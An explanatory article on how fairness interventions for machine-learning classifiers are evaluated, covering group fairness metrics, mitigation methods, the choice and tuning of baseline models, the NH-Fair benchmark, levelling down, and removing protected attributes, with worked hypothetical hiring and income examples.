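# Baselines and Datasets in the Evaluation of Fairness Interventions

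## What a fairness intervention is and how its success is measured

A fairness intervention, also called bias mitigation, alters a machine-learning model, its training data or its outputs to reduce a measured difference between demographic groups. These methods can be considered wherever a model helps decide who gets a job, a loan, bail or medical care. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on the subject, the earliest from 2009. A typical paper proposes one method, tests it on two or three public datasets (most often the Adult census data) and reports that it does better than a comparison model, called the baseline. The value of such a result depends on what the researchers measured and which baseline they chose.

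### Classification and its errors

Most of this research concerns binary classification, in which a model gives each person one of two labels. The developer starts with records of past cases. Each record contains a person's features (education, work history and so on), the true outcome, and a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex, race or age that defines the groups being compared). A learning algorithm, the base model, fits a rule that links features to outcomes. Common choices are logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Most base models produce a score between 0 and 1 for each new person, and a threshold turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who scores 0.5 or more receives the favourable label.

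To judge the result, the developer applies the model to a test set, which is a set of records not used in training, and counts the errors. For example, a hypothetical company uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. Its test set holds 1,000 applicants whose suitability the company already knows, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. A suitable applicant is a "positive", and an invitation to interview is the favourable prediction.

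| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Suitable (positives) | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| True positives: suitable, invited | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| False negatives: suitable, passed over | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| False positives: unsuitable, invited | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| True negatives: unsuitable, passed over | 378 | 352 | 730 |
| Selection rate | 27.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% |
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
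| False positive rate | 10.0% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 93.0% | 87.0% |

The four rates at the foot of the table come from the four counts above them, with TP, FN, FP and TN as the usual abbreviations:

Selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects.

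Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how a group fares. The model is right about 93% of group B and only 83% of group A, yet it invites only half of the suitable applicants from group B, compared with two-thirds of those from group A. Because 90% of group B is unsuitable, a model that rejects nearly everyone in the group will be right about most of them.

### Measuring the difference between groups

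Write S for the protected attribute, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the positive value in both cases. The demographic parity difference is the gap in selection rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)| = 27% − 7% = 20 percentage points

Here P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is the share of group A that receives the favourable prediction. The formula does not use the true labels. A model that made no errors would also have a difference of 20 points on this test set, because 30% of group A and 10% of group B are suitable.

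Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that do use the true labels and that a perfect model always meets. One is equal opportunity, under which suitable people have the same chance of selection whatever their group. The equal opportunity difference measures the departure from it:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)| = 66.7% − 50% = 16.7 points

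Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates as well. That leaves two gaps to report, and Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, take the larger as the equalized odds violation:

max(|TPR of A − TPR of B|, |FPR of A − FPR of B|) = max(16.7, 7.8) = 16.7 points

*Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, follows the same rule. For more than two groups, it defines the demographic parity difference as the highest selection rate minus the lowest.

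Papers use different names and formulas for the same metrics. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the demographic parity difference the statistical parity difference, and they average the two equalized odds gaps, whereas Cruz and Hardt take the larger. Hort and colleagues add the two gaps with their signs, so a gap in favour of group A can cancel one in favour of group B. The company's model has an equalized odds difference of 16.7 points by the maximum, 12.2 by the average and 24.4 by the sum. A reader comparing equalized odds figures from different papers needs to know which formula each one uses.

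Group size also matters. Group B's true positive rate is calculated from 40 people, so one changed prediction moves it by 2.5 points, while moving group A's rate that much takes four or five. Researchers also disagree about which measure suits which decision, and the choice affects the result. The same 1,000 predictions give a gap of 20, 16.7 or 7.8 points, depending on the measure.

### Where an intervention can act

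An intervention can come before training (preprocessing), during it (in-processing) or after it (postprocessing). Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 present interventions on the training data, 212 on the training procedure and 56 on the trained model or its outputs. These counts add up to more than 341 because some publications present more than one type.

Reweighing is a preprocessing method. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it as a less intrusive alternative to changing people's labels: every record stays as it is and receives a weight. For a record from group s with label y, the weight is

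W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y)

The numerator is the share of such records expected if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. If the company's training data had the same make-up as its test set, suitable people from group B would form 4% of the records, against an expected 0.4 × 0.22 = 8.8%, so each would get a weight of 2.2. Suitable people from group A would get a weight of 0.73, and unsuitable people would get 1.11 in group A and 0.87 in group B. After weighting, 22% of each group is positive, and the base model trains on the weighted records. Balanced data is meant to lead to more balanced predictions, but the procedure doesn't check whether it does.

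Exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, does check. The user picks a fairness criterion and a bound ε on how far the model may depart from it. For demographic parity the task becomes:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y), subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group s

The algorithm attaches a penalty to each constraint and trains the base model with a separate weight for each possible error on each person. It then measures how far the resulting classifier violates each constraint, raises the penalties on the violated ones, converts the new penalties into new weights, and trains again. It stops when neither a different classifier nor different penalties could improve the balance of error and penalty by more than a small preset amount. The result is a collection of classifiers,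 from which the system draws one at random to make the prediction for each new person.

The bound ε is a relaxation level, the size of the difference that a method may leave in place. Two groups can still differ by as much as 2ε, because the constraint above compares each group with the whole population, and the two groups can lie on opposite sides of the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, gives this factor of two for grid search reduction, a related method from the same paper as the method above. The constraint applies to the training data, so the gap may be larger for new people.

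Postprocessing changes how a trained model's scores become decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best such rule for a given score. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group, while equalized odds may require randomizing some decisions. The method requires no retraining and no access to the features, but it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction can avoid this requirement because they use the protected attribute only in training.

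The company could try postprocessing by lowering the threshold for group B. Suppose a small reduction brings in 3 more suitable applicants and 5 more unsuitable ones. Group B's true positive rate rises to 57.5% and overall accuracy falls to 86.8%. Suppose instead that a larger reduction brings in 7 more suitable applicants and 17 more unsuitable ones than the original threshold did. Group B's true positive rate is then 67.5%, slightly above group A's, and overall accuracy is 86.0%.

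### Accuracy and fairness on one plane

A low gap alone does not make a model useful. A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label, has a gap of zero on all three measures but cannot help choose anybody. Researchers therefore plot each model as a point, with accuracy on one axis and a fairness measure on the other. The table below gives these coordinates for four models for the company. The last model, also invented, was produced by an in-processing method.

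| Model | Accuracy | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no intervention | 87.0% | 16.7 points |
| Threshold for B slightly lower | 86.8% | 9.2 points |
| Threshold for B much lower | 86.0% | 0.8 points |
| Retrained model | 85.5% | 6.0 points |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The much lower threshold dominates the retrained model because it has higher accuracy and a smaller gap, so anyone who cares only about these two quantities should prefer it. No result in the table dominates any of the other three results, so they form the Pareto frontier, the set of results that cannot be improved on one axis without a loss on the other.

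Whether one model dominates another depends on how the sign of the gap is treated. Chen and colleagues take the absolute value of every gap, so a model that favours group B by five points is as far from equality as one that favours group A by five. Kamiran and Calders kept the sign, so a gap of minus five counts as lower than zero, and a model that reverses the original disadvantage can be on the frontier. They reasoned that a user who wants to go beyond equality should expect to lose accuracy.

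The plane does not rank two points on the frontier against each other. Moving from the original model to the much lower threshold lowers accuracy by one percentage point and removes nearly all of the 16.7-point gap. As a result, 7 more suitable applicants from group B reach an interview, and so do 17 more unsuitable ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on three things that are not in the data: how much a wasted interview costs the company, how much a missed chance harms the applicant, and how much weight equal treatment should carry in its own right. A company can decide by setting a requirement in advance. If it requires a gap of at most 5 points, it will choose the much lower threshold. If it requires an accuracy of at least 86.5% and the smallest gap possible at that accuracy, it will choose the slightly lower one. Setting the requirement is itself the further judgement, because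 it determines which threshold the company chooses.

How steep the exchange is depends on the measure as well as the method. If two groups contain different shares of positives, then demographic parity forces even a perfect model to give up accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders worked out the least it can lose:

loss of accuracy = (smaller group's share of the population) × (reduction in the gap)

For the company this is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. A perfect model can equalise the selection rates with the fewest errors by inviting 80 unsuitable people from group B, which lowers its accuracy to 92%. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require no loss of accuracy from a perfect model, because it already satisfies both. A method can therefore appear to give up a lot of accuracy for the fairness it gains on one plane, but little on another. The much lower threshold almost closes the equal opportunity gap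 but still leaves a demographic parity difference of 14 points.

### What a baseline is for

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for judging how well another, usually more complex, model performs. It helps developers quantify the minimum performance a new model must reach to be useful. In fairness research, the most familiar baseline is a model trained on the same task without an intervention. Kamiran and Calders included such a model in their experiments to show the net reduction in discrimination and the resulting loss of accuracy.

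Comparing an intervention with a single baseline shows only whether it improves on that baseline. Compared with the original model, the company's retrained model looks like a success, cutting the equal opportunity difference from 16.7 points to 6.0 while lowering accuracy by 1.5 points. But this comparison doesn't show that retraining was worthwhile, because changing one threshold reduces the gap further and loses less accuracy. Chen and colleagues raise a related worry, that a gain in fairness may result merely from a loss in performance. Ruling that out requires a baseline that lowers accuracy in some crude way, to show how far the gap falls as a result.

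The right baseline depends on the claim. If researchers claim that their method reduces a gap, they can compare it with the original model. If they claim that it does so with less loss of accuracy than simpler methods, they have to test those methods on the same data, with the same base model and at a comparable relaxation level.

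## The original model as a baseline

The usual case for a fairness intervention rests on a comparison with the original model, the one trained with no intervention. Written out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. The treated model shows a smaller gap between groups than the original model.
2. The researchers trained the original model as well as it could be trained.
3. The original model's gap is real.
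4. No trivial method would do as well.

Therefore the intervention works.

A standard experiment establishes only the first premise. To find out whether the gap is real, researchers have to repeat the training and measure how much the gap varies by chance. To rule out trivial methods, they have to run some, such as suppression (removing the protected attribute from the inputs), a random baseline or a constant classifier. Neither test shows whether they trained the original model well. A poorly trained model can have a larger gap than a well-trained one, and an intervention that removes the excess then gets credit for an improvement that ordinary tuning would have achieved.

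### How studies choose their baselines

The survey by Hort and colleagues shows how much evaluations rely on the original model as a baseline. Of the 341 publications it covers, 324 report experiments, and 15 of those don't compare their results with anything. The survey reports that 308 do (subtraction gives 309) and counts four simple baselines in their comparisons.

| Baseline | Publications | Share of 308 |
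|---|---|---|
| Original model | 254 | 82% |
| Suppression | 30 | 10% |
| Random baseline | 13 | 4% |
| Constant classifier | 4 | 1% |

Hort and colleagues regard improving on the original model as the minimum a method must show, which explains why this baseline is so common. Many publications don't compare their method with any other intervention. This is true of 44% (50 of 114) of those that propose a preprocessing method, 36% for in-processing and 31% for postprocessing. Since the other simple baselines are so rare, most of these papers must have compared their method with the original model alone.

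Most publications (70%) also try their method on only one base model. This is more understandable for in-processing methods, because they change a particular training procedure. Preprocessing methods and most postprocessing methods work with any base model, yet only 35% of publications on preprocessing and 43% of those on postprocessing use more than one.

### One name for many different models

Two papers can both compare a method with "the original model" on the same data but use different baselines, most visibly when their base models differ. *FairGridSearch* (Ma, 2024) tested combinations of base models, interventions and decision thresholds on Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and German Credit (records of loan applicants). The choice of base model changed how well the interventions worked, and the effect was not consistent across the three datasets.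 A result obtained with logistic regression may therefore not hold for gradient boosting.

The decision threshold matters even when the trained model stays the same. Write the demographic parity difference as a function of a threshold t that applies to everyone:

gap(t) = |P(score ≥ t | S = A) − P(score ≥ t | S = B)|

If the threshold t is 0, the model selects everyone, and if t is above every score, it selects nobody. The gap is zero at both extremes and usually larger in between, so the gap that a paper reports is its value at one threshold, often t = 0.5. Strong demographic disparity measures the gap over a range of thresholds, but Hort and colleagues count only one publication that uses it.

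A single setting of the learning algorithm can reverse the direction of the bias. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, examined models that people had published on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions and shared code. Two of the models used the same data, from the lender Home Credit, and the same kind of gradient boosting, but one favoured men and the other favoured women. Biswas and Rajan ran both with various settings and traced the difference to an option that gives more weight to errors on the rarer label. Researchers would therefore set out to remove a bias against women or a bias against men, depending on which of the two they took as their original model.

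The inputs can differ as well. If the original model uses the protected attribute and the treated model doesn't, the comparison tests two changes at once, and removing that input may account for some of the improvement.

The comparison also depends on tuning, the search for good hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree). *OmniFair* (2021), which presents a system for enforcing group fairness with any base model, cites an earlier study called FairPrep. FairPrep found that many fairness papers tuned only the setting that trades accuracy against fairness and neglected the ordinary hyperparameters. This favours the intervention, because the original model has no such setting, so researchers pick from many versions of the treated model but try only one version of the original.

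Ordinary tuning can change the fairness gap a good deal. *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019) used hyperparameter search to make a model fairer without losing predictive power. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, adapted three standard search algorithms to take fairness into account when comparing ordinary candidate models. They tested the algorithms on a real case of fraud in bank account applications and three datasets from the fairness literature. Compared with a search for performance alone, the adapted searches found models that were on average 111% better on fairness and 6% worse on performance, without extra training.

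Better training doesn't have to reduce fairness either. Of the Kaggle models for the Adult data, the most accurate showed less bias than five others. Biswas and Rajan observed this without running a controlled experiment, so it doesn't prove that accuracy causes fairness. But it suggests that a weak original model can make an intervention look good on both accuracy and fairness.

Some comparisons have tuned the original model properly. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues tuned two neural networks without any intervention alongside seven variants of three interventions, training about 3,000 models in all. However, they reported the best test result for each metric separately. A method's accuracy could come from one version and its fairness from another, so perhaps no single model achieved both.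 This makes every method look better, including the untreated networks, and makes it hard to tell how any of them would perform in use. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) plots accuracy and fairness together for many settings and random seeds. It finds that many interventions offer competitive trade-offs after proper tuning and that none excels on every dataset.

### A benchmark with a well-tuned original model

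The most thorough test of the second premise is NH-Fair, a benchmark that Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. Of its seven image datasets, four show people, two show skin conditions, and one, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water backgrounds. The paper reports results for 13 methods, although its text gives the number as 12. They include resampling the data, adversarial training (which tries to hide the protected attribute from the model), penalties on the gap itself, and two general techniques not designed for fairness.

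Every method started from the same network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on a large collection of images. For each pair of method and dataset, Tan and colleagues ran 100 to 200 searches over the optimizer (the procedure that updates the network during training), the learning rate, the weight decay and any settings specific to the method. They used validation images, separate from the training and test images, to choose among the results, and averaged the final figures over five runs. The project used more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

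The search produces many candidate original models, and Tan and colleagues did not simply take the one with the highest overall accuracy. They noted the best accuracy that any candidate reached for each group, and chose the candidate closest to that pair of values:

distance = √[(best for A − accuracy for A)² + (best for B − accuracy for B)²]

Suppose that 80% of people belong to group A and the rest to group B. One candidate is correct for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and another is correct for 88% and 85%. The first has the higher overall accuracy, 88.0% against 87.4%. The rule selects the second because it is only 2 points away from the best accuracies for the two groups, 90% and 85%, while the first is 5 points away.

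Each intervention then has to pass a no-harm rule. For every group a,

error of the treated model on a ≤ error of the original model on a

If an intervention has versions that do better for both groups, Tan and colleagues choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If it has none, they look for versions that help the worse-off group but harm the better-off one, and then for versions that harm both. They reject versions that help only the better-off group.

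On the test images, most interventions did not improve on the original model. The 12 methods other than RandAugment, one of the two general techniques, produced 83 results (one method cannot handle FairFace, which has seven classes). Both groups did better than under the original model in 22 results and worse in 39. The worse-off group gained while the better-off group lost in 9, and the reverse happened in 13. The validation images were also a poor guide to test performance, since a method fell into the same one of these four categories on both sets of images in only about half of the 83 cases.

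Many interventions do not reliably beat a well-tuned original model, but some do on particular data. On Fitz17k, a set of skin images, a method that gives more weight to whichever group has the larger errors reduced the gap from 2.92 to 1.92 points and improved the results for both light and dark skin.

RandAugment did best by the no-harm rule. It trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, such as rotated or shifted ones, and uses no group information. The table compares it with the original model. For the two skin datasets, the performance figure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap is the difference in accuracy or AUC between the two groups, in points.

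| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Original: performance | Original: gap | RandAugment: performance | RandAugment: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 86.57 | 6.76 | 86.72 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 92.75 | 2.26 | 93.19 | 2.34 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Gender | 66.76 | 0.87 | 68.37 | 1.44 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 67.55 | 4.31 | 67.83 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | Malignancy | Age | 88.35 | 4.11 | 89.09 | 4.99 |
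| Fitz17k | Malignancy | Skin type | 89.74 | 2.92 | 91.29 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 85.63 | 2.87 | 86.09 | 3.14 |

RandAugment raised performance on all seven datasets and was in the best category on each. But the gap grew on five of them because the better-off group gained more than the worse-off one. Tan and colleagues describe the technique as consistently delivering gains in parity, which is too strong if parity means equal accuracy. The figures support the claim that it raised overall performance without harming the worse-off group. Several of the differences in the gap are well within the variation between runs.

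### What a weaker original model would have hidden

Tan and colleagues also trained original models with other optimizers and selected them in other ways. Readers can see from their figures how many of the 13 interventions would have appeared to reduce the accuracy gap if the original model had been different.

| Dataset | Original model | Performance | Gap | Interventions with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
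| CelebA | Trained with SGD | 86.57 | 6.76 | 3 of 13 |
| CelebA | Trained with Adam | 86.11 | 7.89 | 12 of 13 |
| Facet | Trained with SGD | 67.55 | 4.31 | 5 of 12 |
| Facet | Trained with AdamW | 67.46 | 6.80 | 12 of 12 |
| HAM10000 | Selected by distance | 88.35 | 4.11 | 6 of 13 |
| HAM10000 | Selected by overall AUC | 88.27 | 5.30 | 10 of 13 |

The Facet rows leave out OxonFair, a postprocessing method whose gap of 5.21 points falls between those of the two original models. Including it would make the counts 5 of 13 and 13 of 13.

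On Facet the two original models are almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone would give a reader no reason to suspect the one trained with AdamW. Every intervention looks like a success when compared with that model. The counts are rough, because Tan and colleagues chose each intervention's final version using their own original model as the reference, and some of the gaps vary a lot from run to run. Still, they show how a paper could reach a favourable result even when the intervention's own figures are correct.

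Tan and colleagues compared how the optimizer, batch size (the number of images the network processes between updates) and network size affected five measures across the seven datasets. The optimizer caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 comparisons. Larger networks were often slightly more accurate but not consistently fairer.

The HAM10000 rows make it unclear what counts as an "original" model. Selecting a model by its distance from the best result for each group requires group labels, so it is arguably an intervention. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues call their fairness-aware search an intervention. But this kind of selection needs no new algorithm, and a developer who has already run a search can apply it with little extra work. If a complicated method cannot beat it, the added complexity is not justified. Reporting one model selected for overall performance and another selected with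 the groups in view avoids the dispute over the name.

NH-Fair provides only limited evidence about the field. Most fairness research uses tables of personal records, and rotating an image has no obvious equivalent for a row of census data. Tan and colleagues used only one protected attribute per dataset and mostly pictures of people. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but they warn against relying on that dataset because a link between a bird and its background may be easier to correct for than a difference between social groups.

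How a method compares with the original model also depends on the measure. MCDP, one of the methods that penalise the gap, came closer than the original model to both demographic parity and equalized odds on all seven datasets, but it lost performance on four of them, including more than 6 points of accuracy on CelebA. Someone who must meet a demographic parity requirement could reasonably prefer MCDP, although most of its results are failures under the no-harm rule.

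### Who gains and who loses when the gap shrinks

A gap between two numbers can shrink because the lower one rises or because the higher one falls. The hypothetical company could close its 16.7-point equal opportunity difference by rejecting another 30 suitable applicants from group A. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 50%, but nobody in group B would be better off.

Something similar happens on the Adult data, where the favourable prediction is an income above $50,000. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) reports the shares of men and of women who received that prediction from an untreated model and under each of three interventions.

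| Model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.89% | 8.77% | 19.12 points |
| Learned fair representations | 17.43% | 17.87% | 0.44 points |
| Adversarial training | 14.48% | 14.12% | 0.36 points |
| Reject option classification | 9.32% | 8.77% | 0.55 points |

The three interventions produced nearly identical gaps between the rates of favourable predictions for men and women, but they changed those rates differently. Learned fair representations, which re-encodes the data to hide the protected attribute, doubled the rate for women. Reject option classification, which changes the model's lower-confidence predictions, did not change the rate for women and removed two-thirds of the favourable predictions for men.

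NH-Fair reports cases in which an intervention lowers accuracy for both groups. On CelebA, GapReg, which penalizes the gap between groups during training, reduced the accuracy gap from 6.76 to 5.90 points. But accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% for the worse-off group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-off group. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this levelling down.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, asked whether levelling down also occurs with tabular data. They applied eight interventions, including reweighing and adversarial training, to five datasets with four base models. Each combination of a dataset, a single protected attribute and a base model formed a task. There were 32 such tasks, and applying every intervention to each gave 256 pairings. They ran each pairing 20 times and tested statistically whether each group's rates had changed.

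| Change in selection rate | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Significant increase | 19 | 164 |
| No significant change | 104 | 84 |
| Significant decrease | 133 | 8 |

True positive rates followed the same pattern, falling for the privileged group in 130 cases and rising for the unprivileged group in 142. With reweighing, for example, the average selection rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% for the privileged group and rose from 34.8% to 38.5% for the unprivileged group. Larger reductions in the gap came with larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged group. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with the levelling down that earlier studies found in image and language tasks. They suggest that interventions on tabular data generalize better from the training data to new people, whereas large image models can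 satisfy a fairness constraint almost perfectly in training but fail to do so on the test set.

"Zero-sum" fits best when the number of selections is limited. If the company can hold only 190 interviews, each extra invitation to group B takes one from group A. Without such a limit, the losses need not equal the gains, and in the study they did not match exactly. MirrorFair, the most recent of the eight methods, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 points.

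Chen, Li and colleagues then tried applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original model's predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this version gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the unprivileged group's rate unchanged in 31. Accuracy was about the same, but the demographic parity difference was worse in 16 tasks and better in only one. A comparison of gaps alone would therefore rank this version lower, even though it spared the privileged group a loss and left the unprivileged group almost unaffected. It requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and it makes slightly more favourable predictions overall.

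Even when we look at each group separately, we still have to decide what counts as harm. Tan and colleagues judge it by accuracy, and Chen, Li and colleagues by selection rates and true positive rates. These measures can conflict. The company's much lower threshold for group B raises that group's true positive rate but cuts its accuracy from 93% to 90.5%. Judged by accuracy, the company has broken the no-harm rule for group B, even though 7 more of the group's suitable applicants now get an interview.

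### Whether a default model is good enough

Researchers who did not tune their original model could defend this choice by arguing that practitioners often deploy models with default settings, so an intervention has to improve on the untuned model. This argument has some merit, because an organisation that runs an untuned model and is considering an intervention wants to know what adopting one would change. It can't learn this from a comparison with a perfectly tuned model that it will never build.

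However, little evidence shows that practitioners leave their models untuned. Tan and colleagues describe nearly the opposite in industry, where developers focus on tuning existing models and seldom try the full range of fairness algorithms. The Kaggle models are better evidence of what people build, though a published notebook is not a deployed system. They don't show a common default either, since two models for the same lender's data were biased in opposite directions.

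Even where the default is what an organisation uses, comparing it with a tuned intervention mixes up two causes:

default gap − treated gap = (default gap − tuned gap) + (tuned gap − treated gap)

An intervention's measured improvement over an untuned model combines the effect of tuning with the effect of the intervention. The CelebA model trained with Adam, used here as a stand-in for an untuned default, has a gap of 7.89 points. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with larger errors, has a gap of 6.31, an apparent improvement of 1.58 points. But switching the original model to SGD accounts for 1.13 of those points, leaving 0.45 for GroupDRO.

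An organisation that can retrain its model with an intervention can usually try a few other settings too, and it should know whether the intervention or the change in settings is responsible for any improvement. If it cannot tune anything, the relevant comparison is between the default model and the intervention at its default settings. Chen, Li and colleagues come close to making this comparison, since they took the settings for three of their four base models from earlier studies. Their results are informative about what happens to each group when someone adds an intervention to a typical model, but they don't establish that a better-tuned original model would have had as large a gap to close.

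## Removing the protected attribute

Suppression means deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs and changing nothing else. If the original model calculates its score from the features X and the attribute S, the suppressed model uses X alone:

original model: score = f(X, S)

suppression: score = g(X)

The developer trains one model with the protected attribute and one without it, using the same records, labels, base model and settings, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the missing column.

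"Fairness through unawareness" covers more than suppression. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes in making decisions. Suppression meets this condition, but so does reweighing if the developer leaves the attribute out of the model's inputs, even though the weights depend on it. The condition concerns only the inputs, so a model can meet it and still have a gap of any size between groups. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) instead aimed for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute.

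Some researchers also remove features correlated with the protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders call this "suppression". They delete sex, then the feature most correlated with it, then the next, and so on, which produces a series of models to compare with.

### How other features stand in for the missing one

A feature that correlates with the protected attribute is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé can reveal a person's gender by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through many small clues combined. The "relationship" column in the Adult data is an unusually obvious proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife", which identify the sex of many married people.

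If men in the data have high incomes more often than women, sex helps to predict income. When the sex column is removed, the learning algorithm can automatically reduce its errors by putting more weight on other features that carry the same information. In the extreme case, the other features X determine the protected attribute S completely, so that S = h(X) for some function h. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley pointed out in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that the developer then loses nothing by deleting the column, because f(X, S) is the same as f(X, h(X)).

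Even a partial proxy can preserve most of a gap. For example, an invented dataset of 1,000 men and 1,000 women has columns for sex, relationship and whether the person has an advanced degree.

| Relationship | Advanced degree | Men | Men with high income | Women | Women with high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Yes | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Husband | No | 400 | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| Wife | Yes | 0 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
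| Wife | No | 0 | 0 | 120 | 66 |
| Neither | Yes | 20 | 11 | 30 | 12 |
| Neither | No | 480 | 72 | 820 | 82 |

Suppose the model predicts a high income whenever at least half of the people with the same inputs have one.

| Inputs | Men selected | Women selected | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, relationship, degree | 52% | 15% | 37 points | 78.25% |
| Relationship, degree | 50% | 15% | 35 points | 78.15% |
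| Degree | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 75.35% |

Removing sex changes the prediction for only 20 people, the men with an advanced degree who are not husbands. Of these men, 11 have a high income, which is enough for a favourable prediction. Without sex, the model pools them with 30 similar women, and 23 of the 50 have a high income, which is too few. The gap shrinks by two points because the 20 men lose a favourable prediction, and no woman gains one. Removing relationship as well closes most of the gap, but accuracy falls by almost three points and both groups receive far fewer favourable predictions.

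Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, trained classifiers to predict sex from the other features in the real Adult data. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers then dropped age, race, marital status and every feature that correlated strongly with any protected attribute. Only six features remained, including occupation, education and weekly working hours, and the AUC was still about 0.80.

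They also looked for signs that models trained without sex relied on this information. For each person whom a model predicted to have a low income, they generated 100 altered profiles that would get the favourable prediction, and checked whether the sex classifier assigned the profile to the other sex. With seven ordinary base models, the predicted sex changed far more often for women than for men, by 67 to 74 percentage points under one way of generating the profiles. So the changes that give a woman a favourable prediction also make her profile look more like a man's. This does not prove that the model uses those features as proxies, because a feature such as working hours can be related to sex and also affect income in its own right.

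### Measured effects of removal

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree with and without the protected attribute on four datasets and measured the demographic parity difference.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Adult | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

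They call the gap that remains after removal the "redlining effect", after the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood instead of by race. On Adult, removing sex left the gap unchanged. On the Dutch data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation, it cut the gap almost in half. A likely reason is that the remaining Dutch columns, such as household position and education, predict sex less well than the values "husband" and "wife" in Adult.

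Because of this difference, outperforming suppression on the Dutch data is stronger evidence for a method than outperforming it on Adult, where suppression has little effect. With a nearest-neighbour model, removing sex lowered Adult's gap of 17.93% only slightly, whereas preferential sampling, which duplicates and deletes records close to the decision boundary, lowered it to 0.11%.

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested removal more widely in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They dropped the protected attribute from six datasets and recorded the change in the equal opportunity difference. The difference fell by 9 points on Adult, 5 on COMPAS, 3 on a bank marketing dataset, 3 on law school records and 2 on student grades. It rose by 5 points on a heart disease dataset, but that dataset has only 297 patients, so the rise may well be due to chance.

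The fall on Adult doesn't necessarily contradict the decision tree result, because the two experiments used different measures and different selections of Adult's columns. Removing sex can bring the true positive rates of men and women closer together while leaving their selection rates as far apart as before. The fall also seems to conflict with earlier work, cited by Chen and colleagues, in which ignoring the protected attribute left a similar level of unfairness, but it is too broad to conclude that suppression doesn't work on Adult.

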